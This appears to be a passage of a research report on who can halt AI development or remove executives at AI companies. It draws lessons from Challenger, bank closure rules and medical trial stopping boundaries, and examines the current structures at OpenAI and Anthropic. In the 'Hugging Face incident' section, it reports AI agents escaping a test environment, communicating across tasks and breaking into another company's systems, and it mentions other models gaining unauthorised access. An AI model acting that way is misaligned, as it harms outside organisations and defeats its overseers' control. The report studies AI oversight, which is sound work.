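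### Did the guardians defeat their own missions?

Critics usually say mission guardians will do too little, because investors, partners and staff with shares all push them towards profit. Fried and Reiter argue that guardians may also do too much. Investors cannot replace them, and it is hard to pay them for pursuing the mission well because success is so hard to measure. Guardians may therefore hurt investors and also achieve the opposite of what they wanted. Fried and Reiter call this "double trouble" and say it happened at both Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI.

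Ben & Jerry's directors wanted to end sales in Israel, but the licensee became an owner who could sell there indefinitely. OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman at least partly over safety, but he stayed and most of them left. Sutskever, Murati and other safety-minded researchers later left too, some to start competing companies. In Gioino's article, Fried says he does not think the directors were bad people, but he says "overall safety has been harmed" by their attempt to increase it.

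Whether either attempt backfired depends on what would have happened without it. If the Ben & Jerry's directors had done nothing, Zinger's licence would probably have stayed in force and the sales would have continued. The directors lost the chance to end those sales later, but they got the English brand name off the product and a promise of money for Palestinian farmers, which they later accused Unilever of breaking. Fried and Reiter suggest that taking a stand may have mattered more to the directors than succeeding. If so, the decision was not a complete failure by their own standards.

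It is harder to guess what would have happened at OpenAI if the board had not acted. Sutskever had wanted Altman gone for at least a year, and Murati had been recording complaints since 2022, so both might have left anyway. Other AI companies were also trying to hire people like them. But Toner and McCauley would probably have kept their seats for some time, and their departure removed two directors who were willing to challenge Altman. The attempt to remove Altman probably weakened oversight within the board, but how much it changed the safety of OpenAI's products is unknown.

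The harm to investors is also less certain than the totals suggest. Unilever published disappointing results at about the time of the announcement, and rising commodity prices were hurting its profits. Jope's departure followed both the boycott and a failed attempt to buy a large healthcare business. OpenAI's investors nearly lost a great deal, but the agreement to bring Altman back prevented that.

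Fried and Reiter know of only three companies where guardians can override investors and the mission sharply conflicts with profit. The third is Anthropic, which differs from the other two because a large majority of its stockholders can remove the guardians. Fried and Reiter exclude Novo Nordisk and Hershey, whose controlling foundation and trust have aims closer to those of investors, and companies such as Patagonia that have no outside investors. These exclusions make sense for studying severe conflict, but they mean that "two out of three" can't be used as a failure rate for mission-controlled companies in general. Fried and Reiter also acknowledge that guardians might work well for long periods, as they did at Ben & Jerry's for 20 years.

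They doubt that either crisis would have happened under ordinary directors, who answer to people with money at stake. Market Basket in 2014 is evidence against this. Its majority owners chose the directors who dismissed Demoulas, and the staff still nearly shut the company down. Virginia's board made many of the same mistakes as OpenAI's, even though the governor could replace it. Accountability to an owner or a governor may make a board give way sooner, but it does not reliably stop the board from starting a fight it will lose.

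Fried was also an expert witness in a confidential arbitration related to a dispute the paper covers. He discloses this, but not which dispute or which side called him. Readers can check most of the chronology, since the paper cites court filings from both sides and press reports, but its judgements about the directors need more care. For example, Fried and Reiter argue that the decision on Israel fell outside the company's historical mission and broke a requirement to be nonpartisan. But the same mission statement includes the aim to "eliminate injustices in our local, national and international communities", which the directors could reasonably have cited in their favour.

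### The dismissals nobody remembers

People remember the cases in this section because they were dramatic, which makes reversals look more common than they are. Suppose boards dismiss 1,000 chief executives and later reinstate ten. If every reversal becomes famous, but only one in 100 of the other dismissals does, the public will remember about ten of each. About half of the famous dismissals will have been reversed, although 99 per cent of all dismissals held.

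Successful dismissals are easy to miss because boards and executives often prefer to describe them as something else. Gentry and colleagues give the example of Ray Irani, who ran Occidental Petroleum for 20 years. Large investors demanded change in 2010, and the board announced that he would step down as chief executive but stay on as executive chairman. An earlier dataset recorded this as a voluntary departure, but they think the board negotiated his removal. When they compared their data with three earlier datasets, they found that 10 to 25 per cent of departures were classified as dismissals in one source but not in another.

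The databases probably miss some reversals too. Gentry and colleagues discarded 2,434 apparent departures because nothing relevant had happened, including cases where the chief executive was still in office. A dismissal that a board reversed within five days could easily end up in that group, so these data cannot show how often boards reinstate a chief executive they have dismissed.

Mission decisions have the same problem. Without the lawsuit over Israel, outsiders might never have heard the directors' claim that they had saved the Vermont factory. Other guardians may also have stopped harmful plans, or failed to object to them, without leaving much evidence.

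Even if 99 per cent of dismissals last, that figure would not give the odds for a dismissal at a leading AI company. Most of the dismissals that Gentry and colleagues recorded followed poor performance, and staff are unlikely to threaten to resign in support of a chief executive whose company is failing. A better comparison would be boards that dismissed the popular chief executive of a thriving business. Such dismissals are rare, and the ones that lasted may be the hardest to find.

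## Orders to stop in spaceflight, banking and medical trials

Most of the boards discussed so far were trying to remove a person. Spaceflight, banking and medicine have people whose job includes stopping an activity when it becomes too dangerous, so their records are a better guide to what makes a halt last.

### The night before the Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed to keep hot gas inside one of its booster rockets. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had warned NASA the evening before that the rings might not seal in the cold. The Rogers Commission, appointed by the president to investigate the accident, questioned those involved within weeks.

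Thiokol presented its case in a telephone conference that began at about 8:45 p.m. Robert Lund, its vice president for engineering, recommended against launching if the rings would be colder than 53°F (12°C), the lowest ring temperature on any earlier flight. The forecast for the launch was about 26°F (−3°C). More gas had leaked past the rings on that 53-degree flight than on any other, but some had also leaked on a flight at 75°F. When someone asked Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, to quantify his concern, he said he didn't have the data to do so.

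George Hardy, a senior engineer at the NASA centre in charge of the boosters, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against Thiokol's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, NASA's manager for the boosters, objected that Thiokol was in effect proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without such a rule. Joe Kilminster, who ran the booster programme at Thiokol, at first supported his engineers, then asked for five minutes to talk in private.

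The private discussion lasted about half an hour. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch, using a sketch and photographs, until they saw that they were making no progress. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager there, said they had to make a management decision. By Boisjoly's account, Mason asked Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Mason, Lund, Kilminster and a fourth manager then decided to recommend the launch. Kilminster rejoined the call and read out their reasons. When a NASA official asked whether anyone disagreed, nobody spoke.

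Thiokol could in effect have stopped the launch that evening, since Hardy had said that NASA would respect its objection. It withdrew the objection within hours, although nobody had threatened to resign or cancel a contract. The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers changed their position "in order to accommodate a major customer". Mason denied that NASA's comments had made much difference to him. Lund told the commission that Thiokol had always had to prove to NASA that it was ready to fly, but that evening he found himself trying to prove the opposite, and "we couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work".

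The managers did have technical arguments. In tests, Thiokol had cut large pieces out of some rings and found that they still sealed, which Mason thought had not come across clearly in the first discussion. But Thiokol already had those results when it advised against the launch. The main change since then was the customer's reaction, so the managers seem to have yielded to pressure more than they learned anything new. The reaction probably worked partly by raising doubts about the analysis, since Lund said that Hardy's remark had made him wonder what he had missed.

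The dispute also never reached the officials with the final say. Four senior NASA officials, including the launch director, told the commission they had not known about Thiokol's objections. The launch director said he would not have launched below 53 degrees if he had known, though he said so after the accident.

NASA already had a formal restriction that might have forced it to deal with the seal problem. In 1985, after a seal failed on an earlier flight, Mulloy placed a launch constraint on the boosters. He could also waive it, and he did so for six flights in a row without his superiors' knowledge. Such a restriction gives little protection if the manager responsible for keeping the programme moving can waive it alone.

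### Did pressure cause the decision?

The sociologist Diane Vaughan argues that managers did not knowingly take a reckless gamble. In *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998), she argues that they followed NASA's procedures throughout, including when they waived the constraint. She had expected to find that they broke the rules but changed her mind after reading the original documents, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*.

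In Vaughan's account, the decision began years earlier. When a booster came back damaged, engineers looked for a local cause, fixed it and classed the remaining risk as acceptable. The next flights often came back undamaged, which seemed to confirm their judgement. She calls this the "normalization of deviance", in which people gradually come to accept something they would once have treated as a warning. By January 1986 the engineers' own earlier analyses supported flying, and the engineers had one evening to overturn them.

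Normal procedure then made it harder for Thiokol's engineers to stop the launch. They hurried to finish before midnight, when expensive launch preparations would begin, and NASA's managers found errors in their charts. NASA expected numbers, but the engineers had mostly observations and judgement. Because the groups were in three places, the engineers could not tell that people elsewhere expected them to stop the launch. All but one of the engineers thought the cold would cause more damage but not a disaster. The one who feared a disaster kept quiet because of NASA's norms about who could speak.

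Two of the commission's investigators later plotted damage against temperature for all the flights and found a clear link. The engineers could have made the same chart that night, but nobody thought of it. Vaughan argues that it made sense for NASA to demand rigorous numbers when someone wanted to launch, but that NASA should have accepted expert intuition as a reason to wait.

Vaughan accepts that pressure to keep to the schedule "played a critical role", and writes that NASA's managers challenged Thiokol harshly enough to intimidate its staff. Her account better explains why the warning was weak and why reasonable people accepted the risk. It explains less well why Thiokol changed its recommendation after half an hour of private discussion, because the record of earlier flights did not change in that time.

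Boards at AI companies could face both problems. If a company releases one model after another and fixes each minor incident as it comes up, its staff may start to see such incidents as normal. Directors who want a halt would then have to show why the next model is different. Knowing about the danger may not prevent this. NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003, and the investigators, who included Vaughan, reached similar conclusions.

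### Closing banks before elections

Bank regulators have to close failing banks. A delay can be expensive, because a bank with little of its own money left may keep losing other people's money. But closing a bank immediately hurts its owners, staff and borrowers, and voters may blame the government.

In *The Politics of Bank Failures* (2005), Craig Brown and Serdar Dinç studied 164 large banks in 21 emerging economies. Between 1994 and 2000, 40 of the banks failed. Governments were much less likely to take over a failing bank or withdraw its licence shortly before an election than after one. Because so few banks failed, any estimate of the size of the effect is rough.

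Liu and Ngo (2013), in *Elections, Political Competition and Bank Failure*, found the same pattern in a much larger American sample. They used elections for state governor, whose dates are set by law and vary from state to state. Banks were about 45 per cent less likely to fail in the year before an election than at other times.

The simple counts are almost the same, with 941 banks failing in the year before an election and 963 in the year after. The 45 per cent figure comes from statistical models that use banks' accounts and allow for financial crises, which caused most of the failures. Liu and Ngo got similar results from several versions of the models, so the effect is probably real, but the estimate of its size depends on how well they separated the effect of elections from other causes.

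The drop was about twice as large where the governor's party also controlled both houses of the state legislature, and these cases accounted for the whole average effect. Close elections made no clear difference, though they should give politicians the strongest reason to want a delay. This suggests that politicians' ability to interfere matters more than their motive. If the same is true of companies, a board needs protection mainly from opponents who can change its decision or replace its members.

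Legal independence may not be enough to protect a regulator from political pressure. Müller (2019), in *Electoral cycles in macroprudential regulation*, studied 221 elections in 58 countries. During credit booms, authorities were less likely to tighten limits on mortgages and consumer loans before an election. Central banks are often independent of government, but Müller found little evidence that they were less affected than other authorities when making these decisions. Unlike Liu and Ngo, he found a stronger effect when the election result was uncertain.

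### The American rule of 1991

The United States tried to solve the problem by taking some of the decision away from regulators. According to the OCC's *Prompt Corrective Action* (2013), the regulation for national banks, a 1991 law created a system called prompt corrective action. Under this system, what regulators must do depends on a bank's capital. Capital is roughly the value of a bank's assets minus its debts, and it absorbs losses before they reach depositors or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits.

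The FDIC's *Prompt Corrective Action* (2022) lists five categories. The table gives two of the main ratios. The total capital ratio compares capital with assets weighted by risk, and the leverage ratio compares a narrower measure of capital with unweighted assets.

| Category | Total capital ratio | Leverage ratio | Main consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | 5% or more | Few restrictions |
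| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | 4% or more | Limits on some deposits |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8% | Below 4% | No payouts to owners, limited growth, and a recovery plan within 45 days |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | Below 3% | Limits on executives' pay, and further measures that can include replacing the board |
| Critically undercapitalised | Uses a different measure | Tangible equity of 2% of total assets or less | Normally closed or taken over within 90 days |

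A bank with $1 billion of assets becomes critically undercapitalised when its tangible equity, a strict measure of capital, falls to $20 million. Its regulator then has 90 days to appoint a receiver or conservator to take control. The regulator can take another course only if it documents why that would work better and the FDIC agrees. That decision expires after at most 90 days, so the regulator must then justify any further delay.

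The regulator also has a final deadline. It must appoint a receiver if the bank is still critically undercapitalised, on average, during the calendar quarter that begins 270 days after it entered that category. A bank is exempt only if it is solvent, keeps to an approved recovery plan, is profitable or improving, and is reducing its share of bad loans. The heads of both agencies must also certify that they do not expect it to fail.

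Under this rule, the people who want to wait have to prove their case, whereas at Thiokol the burden fell on those who wanted to stop. Similarly, regulators can order a weak bank to dismiss a director or senior executive, who then normally has ten days to ask for reinstatement. To be reinstated, they have to show that staying would materially strengthen the bank.

Regulators can move a bank down one category because of unsafe practices, even if its ratios look adequate. But they cannot use this power to put a bank in the lowest category, which depends only on the ratio.

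### Did the rule end delay?

The rule did not end political interference. In January 2009 the FDIC tried to seize AmTrust, a savings bank in Cleveland that had missed a deadline to raise new capital. Liu and Ngo recount that a congressman and the city's mayor persuaded the Treasury and the White House to stop the seizure. The FDIC took over the bank 11 months later. AmTrust's common equity had fallen by $667 million in a year, to $276 million, and its failure cost the insurance fund $2 billion.

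AmTrust had about $12 billion of assets when it failed, so its common equity was still about 2.3 per cent of assets. The rule uses a slightly different measure, but the bank may never have reached the 2 per cent trigger before the FDIC closed it. A failing bank's accounts often show its losses late, so politicians who want to protect the bank can press regulators before the deadline starts to run.

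The wider evidence is also discouraging. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed the rule in 2011, after the financial crisis. It found that every bank that went through the process because of low capital and then failed cost the insurance fund money. Relative to the banks' assets, the losses were about as large as those at failed banks that had not gone through the process. The rule may still have helped, since regulators might have waited even longer without it, and some banks recovered.

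Liu and Ngo's estimate cannot settle the question either, because it uses bank failures from 1976 to 2010 and so averages the years before and after the rule. The rule almost certainly limits how long regulators can wait once a bank reaches the trigger, but it does much less to prevent delays before then.

### Stopping a medical trial

Many large medical trials have a data monitoring committee, a small group of doctors and statisticians who do not run the trial and should have no financial interest in its result. The committee sees how patients in each group are doing during the trial. The researchers and the sponsor, who pays for the trial or takes responsibility for it, usually do not see these results, so they have less opportunity to argue about them early on.

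The committee should not stop the trial the first time one treatment looks better, because the difference may be due to chance. When two treatments are equally good, the usual statistical test still finds a difference 5 per cent of the time. If the committee applies that test at five points during the trial, the chance of at least one such false alarm rises to about 14 per cent.

A stopping boundary corrects for this. Before the trial begins, statisticians decide how large a difference must be at each check to justify stopping. They measure it by *z*, the difference between the groups divided by its standard error, which is the typical size of a chance difference. In a common method that Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming published in 1979, the boundary at check *k* of five is

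*z* = 2.04 × √(5/*k*).

| Check | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop if *z* is at least | 4.56 | 3.23 | 2.63 | 2.28 | 2.04 |

A trial with a *z* of 2.5 would continue at the second check but stop at the fourth. The chance of a false alarm across all the checks stays at 5 per cent. The committee knows what would justify a halt before anyone knows which side the results will favour.

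The Women's Health Initiative, a large American research programme, shows how this can work when the treatment is popular. One of its trials gave 16,608 women either a combination of two hormones or a placebo. Millions of women were already taking the hormones, and many doctors believed they protected the heart. In 1999 the monitoring committee saw early signs of harm to the heart and circulation, but the results had not crossed a boundary for stopping the trial. The committee let the trial continue and had the participants told about the risks.

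In May 2002, the result for breast cancer crossed its boundary for harm, with a *z* of 3.19 against a limit of 2.32. About 38 of every 10,000 women taking hormones developed breast cancer each year, compared with 30 of every 10,000 taking the placebo. A combined index of the main risks and benefits also pointed towards harm. The committee recommended stopping, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government agency that sponsored the trial, ended it that summer, about three years early.

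The committee did not make the final decision. Monitoring committees normally advise, and the sponsor or a steering committee that runs the trial decides. In the United States, if a sponsor ignores a warning, the Food and Drug Administration can suspend a drug trial, and the ethics board that approved the trial can withdraw its approval.

Sponsors are sometimes more cautious than their committees. In 2004 the NIH stopped early a companion trial that tested one of the two hormones on its own, because of an increased risk of stroke, although the results had not crossed a stopping boundary and the committee was divided. Sponsors can also stop trials for business reasons, and the company paying for CONVINCE, a large trial of a blood-pressure drug, did so two years early.

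Committees meet in private and usually promise confidentiality, so nobody knows how often sponsors press them to let a trial continue. Few cases of a sponsor overruling a recommendation to stop have become public. A dispute over the reporting of results became public in March 2021, when the committee for AstraZeneca's American trial of a Covid vaccine objected that the company might have used outdated data in an announcement. The committee had no power to correct the announcement, but it told a government institute, which published the objection within a day. The company soon lowered its estimate of the vaccine's efficacy from 79 to 76 per cent.

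### What an AI halt could copy

Thiokol's halt lacked several things that bank regulators and trial committees have.

| | Challenger | American banks | Medical trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable trigger | No agreed temperature limit | Capital ratios | Difference between two groups of patients |
| Rule fixed beforehand | A constraint that one manager could waive | Yes, with deadlines | Yes, though the committee also uses judgement |
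| Outsiders with no stake | No, only the supplier and its customer | Regulators, though politicians can press them | Usually |
| Legal backing | None for Thiokol's engineers | Federal law | Regulators and ethics boards can stop a trial |

These differences may not explain why some halts were more reliable, because bank regulators and trial committees also make the same kind of decision repeatedly, while Thiokol's engineers faced an unfamiliar one late at night. But each feature weakens a particular kind of pressure documented in the Challenger record.

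An AI company could set triggers in advance for stopping work on a model, and some have done so. The bank rule suggests how to make a trigger harder to ignore. Once a model reached it, work would stop unless the board recorded its reasons for continuing, an outside body agreed, and both renewed the decision every few weeks. Directors under pressure could then defend the halt by citing a rule everyone had already accepted. The rule would fail, as NASA's launch constraint did, if the managers it restrained could waive it.

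The company could also appoint outsiders with no shares in it and no hope of future work from it. They would need direct access to test results. The sponsor of a medical trial usually cannot see the early results, which gives the trial committee an advantage. This would be hard to copy at an AI company, because its staff run many of the tests and would know about a bad result before any committee did.

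Legal backing has to come mostly from governments, because a company that gives a committee contractual rights usually keeps some way of changing them. A regulator that could suspend a release would also make it harder for staff to defeat a halt by moving to a competitor, if the same rules applied there.

The measurable trigger is the hardest feature to copy. A bank's capital ratio can mislead, but everyone agrees on its units and on what happens when capital runs out. A board has no similar scale for how close a model is to causing a catastrophe. A test can show that a model is able to complete a dangerous task, but a model that fails may still be capable of it, because the testers may not have found the right instructions or given it the right tools.

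Even a long run of clean tests leaves a lot of uncertainty. A model that misbehaves 1 per cent of the time would still pass 300 independent tests about 5 per cent of the time, so 300 clean results cannot confidently rule out that rate. At that rate, a model used a million times a day in similar conditions would misbehave about 10,000 times a day.

A company could borrow more directly from medicine for harms that are frequent and individually small. It could release a model to a limited group, compare its rate of incidents with an earlier model's, and stop if the difference exceeded a limit set in advance. This would not work for a danger that the company must prevent the first time, because there would be no cases to count. The board would then have to act on the judgement of people who, like Boisjoly, could not quantify their concern.

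## Who can halt or remove at OpenAI and Anthropic now

At OpenAI, a committee can stop the release of a model on its own authority. At Anthropic, a trust chooses most of the directors but cannot itself stop a release. OpenAI agreed to its current arrangement with the attorneys general of California and Delaware in October 2025, and Anthropic changed its shareholders' voting rights just before it sold shares to the public in November 2026.

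### What OpenAI promised two attorneys general

The attorneys general of both states agreed not to object to OpenAI turning its business into a public benefit corporation, and in return OpenAI made a series of commitments. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) records them.

The OpenAI Foundation can appoint and remove the company's directors as long as it holds its special class of shares. The company also needs the foundation's written approval to change its mission or sell itself. The foundation must give California's attorney general at least 21 days' notice before agreeing to any material reduction in its rights.

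Other shareholders can remove directors too, but only by a two-thirds vote, and they can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025). The foundation held 26 per cent of the shares at the time. If every share carried a vote, removing a director whom the foundation wanted to keep would have taken about 90 per cent of the other shares, and the foundation would then have chosen the replacement.

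On safety and security issues, OpenAI's directors may consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. Directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation have to balance the two. An OpenAI director can therefore vote to halt a dangerous model without arguing that stockholders will benefit, and would break the charter by letting it through because it will make money.

The power to halt belongs to the Safety and Security Committee, part of the foundation's board. Under the memorandum, the committee is to receive a contract with "an effective approval right" over what the company does about safety and security. The committee can require precautions, including a halt to a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the foundation's board but not the company's. He may attend all the company's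 board meetings and receives the same information as its directors.

The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists much the same commitments, so OpenAI has to satisfy two states. The California agreement ends only if both sides consent in writing, and a San Francisco court settles disputes about it. OpenAI therefore cannot abandon these commitments as easily as it could revise its own safety policy.

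The committee might also have the support of the attorneys general, whereas OpenAI's directors had no such outside authority behind them in November 2023. Not For Private Gain argues that the attorneys general could even intervene if the committee let a dangerous model through for commercial reasons. But they cannot stop engineers from quitting if the engineers turn against the board.

The memorandum is less clear about work before a release. It mentions the committee's oversight of "model development and deployment", but the only power to halt that it describes is over releases. Whether the committee could also stop training or the use of a model inside the company depends on how OpenAI interprets "safety and security". As of September 2026, OpenAI had not publicly explained its interpretation or published the 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's authority.

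### Two delays and no pushback

Kolter testified at the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay". He said it had also held up models on many other occasions by asking for more information before its final review, and that it had met no pushback. The quotation comes from Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that is critical of the restructuring but calls the testimony encouraging.

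It is encouraging, because a power that a committee uses occasionally is more credible than one it has never tried. If OpenAI's managers have got used to waiting for the committee, they may also wait when the stakes are higher, and that shared expectation would let the board exercise its authority without a struggle over it.

But the published extracts do not show which models the committee delayed, for how long or why, or whether it did so before or after the 2025 agreements. A delay of a few days to finish a test would do OpenAI little harm. Kolter also spoke of requests, although the committee can give orders. It may have asked only for delays that it expected management to accept, much as the directors in Warther's model speak up only when they are fairly sure of support. Kolter had some reason to present the committee's relationship with management as good, since he was testifying as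 its chair in a case about whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission.

The testimony therefore raises the estimate of P(*A* | *C*), the chance that the committee acts when it should. It provides almost no evidence about P(*L* | *A*, *C*), the chance that the committee's decision would last, because nobody tried to overturn one of its decisions.

### The Hugging Face incident

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Not For Private Gain has assembled a chronology, largely from what OpenAI and its researchers have disclosed. It contains several points at which somebody could have stopped the work:

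- In May, a team noticed that agents working on separate tasks were communicating with each other, but did not understand what this meant.
- On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to a particular evaluation and advised that stopping it "was not required".
- On 4 July, the agents' activity crashed an internal server. OpenAI fixed the server and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July.
- After the break-in, OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible, and did so only once Hugging Face had made the attack public.

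Employees made these decisions. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the Safety and Security Committee about the earlier problems or whether the committee had any part in what followed. OpenAI has said the committee will oversee its investigation.

If the committee knew in June that agents were getting around their restrictions, it let the work continue despite having good grounds to intervene. If it did not know, its authority was only formal, as in Aghion and Tirole's model, where the people who have the facts effectively decide. The committee would be less to blame in the second case, but the problem would be harder to fix, because the committee depends on the staff it oversees to recognise and report dangers. Some of those staff saw the signs in this case and misjudged them.

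The models were also unreleased when the harm happened, and the committee's clearest power is to stop a release. A body that can act only at release may be too late to stop systems from causing damage during testing.

Not For Private Gain notes that models from Anthropic and Meta have also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, although it considers OpenAI's incident the most serious.

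### The pause over Astra

OpenAI did pause some of the training and evaluation of its next model, Astra, that summer. Astra was approaching the level of hacking ability that OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, defines as critical. On 18 August the company announced that it would adopt new safeguards, revise the policy and slow its training in the meantime. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August and has since released Astra.

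The Preparedness Framework calls for OpenAI to stop developing a model once it reaches a critical level. OpenAI had also said it would update the policy before any model reached that level, because the existing version did not specify safeguards for such models. It had not updated the policy since April 2025, so it was still choosing the safeguards when it needed them.

Not For Private Gain objects that a policy rewritten after an incident does not serve its purpose. The objection seems fair, because the rule set a trigger for stopping work but no conditions for resuming it, and the company wrote those conditions while it was eager to get back to work. NASA's launch constraint had a similar weakness, since the manager it restrained could waive it. Still, OpenAI interrupted expensive work on its most important model, whereas Morton Thiokol and NASA failed to stop the Challenger launch in 1986.

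Altman accepted the need for this pause, and there is no sign that the committee had to impose it, so the pause did not test the committee's power.

### The same people on both boards

In September 2026, Kolter was the only member of the foundation's board who did not also sit on the company's. The 2025 agreements required the foundation to have a second such director within a year of the restructuring, which OpenAI completed on 28 October 2025. They also required the company to report publicly at least once a year on its progress towards the mission. Not For Private Gain found in September that OpenAI had not yet designated the director or published its first report, with about a month to go.

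OpenAI had appointed two new directors by then, David Vélez and Robin Vince, but it put them on the boards of both the foundation and the company. Each runs a company that OpenAI features on its website as a customer. Neither appointment made the foundation more independent of the company, though both directors may be able to oppose Altman.

A second foundation-only director would help more with halts than with dismissals. Two people cannot outvote the rest of the foundation's board to replace the company's directors, but they could support each other on safety questions. Asch's experiments suggest that having one ally makes it much easier to hold out against a group.

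The committee also seems short of staff. Its members work part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the foundation employed anyone to help them oversee the company, although the foundation had hired people to manage its grants. The foundation had no chief executive either. Under the California Attorney General's agreement, the company must provide the staff and services that the foundation reasonably needs, free of charge, and the foundation's board decides any disagreement over what is needed. The foundation's directors could therefore get the committee a staff by insisting on one.

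The foundation has financial reasons to avoid a halt. Its stake in OpenAI was worth close to $200 billion in September 2026, so a halt that reduced the company's value by a tenth would cost the foundation nearly $20 billion that it could otherwise spend on charity. The foundation will also receive more shares if OpenAI's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years, which Not For Private Gain warns could bias the committee towards moving quickly. The mission-only rule forbids the committee from considering stockholders' profits, but outsiders would struggle to tell whether its members had followed the rule.

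OpenAI is reportedly planning to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner. Fortune (2026) reports a prediction that it might ask the attorneys general to change the 2025 agreement if its structure held down the share price. They could refuse, but both are elected officials, and the California agreement credits OpenAI with thousands of jobs and more than $1 billion a year for the state's economy.

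### Anthropic's four seats out of seven

Anthropic (2026) announced that its public offering had closed on 20 November 2026. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed three days earlier, describes five classes of shares:

| Class | Main holders | What they vote on |
|---|---|---|
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing a majority of the directors |
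| F | The seven co-founders, through a company they own | 50.1% of the general vote |
| A | Public investors, among others | The other 49.9% of the general vote |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters |
| N | Mostly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires it |

According to Zinner (2026), the trust elects four of the seven directors, and the general vote elects the other three. The founders' single share alone decides the general vote, although together they own only about a tenth of the company. Zinner's newsletter article, *Anthropic After the IPO*, cites the final prospectus and lists a bot as its co-author.

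The founders can direct the share's votes only if most of them agree. Otherwise, Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, the votes are split in the same proportions as the public's. The share disappears once the arrangement has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

The trust cannot order a halt directly. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, reports that the October filing explicitly denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. They can advise and choose directors. To stop a release that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, was determined to make, they would have to persuade their four directors to vote for a halt, or replace any who refused. If the other three directors opposed the halt, all four would have to vote for it. If each had an independent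 90 per cent chance of doing so, the halt would pass about 66 per cent of the time.

Even that assumes the trust has four directors in office. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Jay Kreps resigned from one of the trust's seats in May 2026 and that the seat was still empty in early October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders: Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei, and Yasmin Razavi. The charter then in force let the chief executive break a tie if he was a director and had no conflict of interest. For about five months, Amodei could therefore have defeated a halt that all three of the trust's directors supported. A tied vote on his own dismissal would presumably have failed too.

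The trustees had a majority on paper but left it unfilled while Anthropic was preparing for its offering. The delay doesn't show that they were afraid of anyone, because finding a director for one of the world's most valuable companies can easily take months. According to Zinner, one of the trust's four seats also requires additional approval. Without it, the trust could fill only three of the seven seats by itself.

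The trust receives advance notice of certain actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model to someone else, which gives it time to act through its directors. This right is useful because directors can lose a dispute through a transfer, as Ben & Jerry's directors did when their parent company handed the business in Israel to someone they did not control.

### The trustees and the directors they chose

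Morley and colleagues, the lawyers who designed the trust, wrote in 2023 that it would bring together experts in AI and ethics. By October 2026 it had four trustees and one vacancy. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health charity. Richard Fontaine heads a national security think tank. Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, joined in June, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist, in October.

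In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) criticizes the trust for looking like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". But the trustees' backgrounds could help them under pressure. They have careers and reputations outside the AI industry, so they have less to fear from its disapproval. Anthropic also describes them as financially disinterested, and Bernanke has made unpopular decisions in a crisis. Their weakness is more likely to be a lack of information. If they cannot judge a technical dispute about a model, they will have to rely on the company or on their directors.

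Appointing directors is the one power the trust is known to have used. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that the trust had chosen Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis. The trust's other directors in early October were Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, and Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft. All three have run or helped to run very large businesses. Narasimhan also has relevant experience from his years in an industry where regulators decide whether a product is safe enough to sell. But in Jiang and colleagues' Chinese data, heads of other companies were the directors least likely to dissent, which is a small reason to doubt that a board of executives would confront another executive.

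A trustee can serve any number of one-year terms. Because the trustees make the appointments, nobody at Anthropic can decline to reappoint a troublesome trustee, but the other trustees can.

### Who can overrule the trust

Before the offering, stockholders reportedly needed 85 per cent of the voting power to use the trust's override clause. The clause was not in the company's charter. loops found that the charter let the trust's share become an ordinary one only with the trust's consent, and inferred that the clause must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published by early October.

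The offering seems to have changed who can use the clause. On Mowshowitz's reading of the October filing, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. This is presumably one of the limited matters on which employees can vote with their new class of shares.

If the test were still 85 per cent of the general vote, the founders would supply 50.1 points and need another 34.9 from the public's shares, or about 70 per cent of the public votes. Investors could never reach the threshold alone because they hold only 49.9 per cent of the vote. Any rule that requires a majority of the general vote gives the founders a veto over the override. This protects the trust from investors who want to end it, as long as the founders disagree with them.

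It protects the trust much less if the founders themselves want to overrule it. Dario and Daniela Amodei are two of the seven founders. If the trust's directors dismissed Dario, the two of them would need the support of two more founders to control how the founders' share voted, and then the support of enough employees. An 85 per cent threshold among staff would not have stopped OpenAI's employees in 2023, since 97 per cent of them signed the letter demanding Altman's return.

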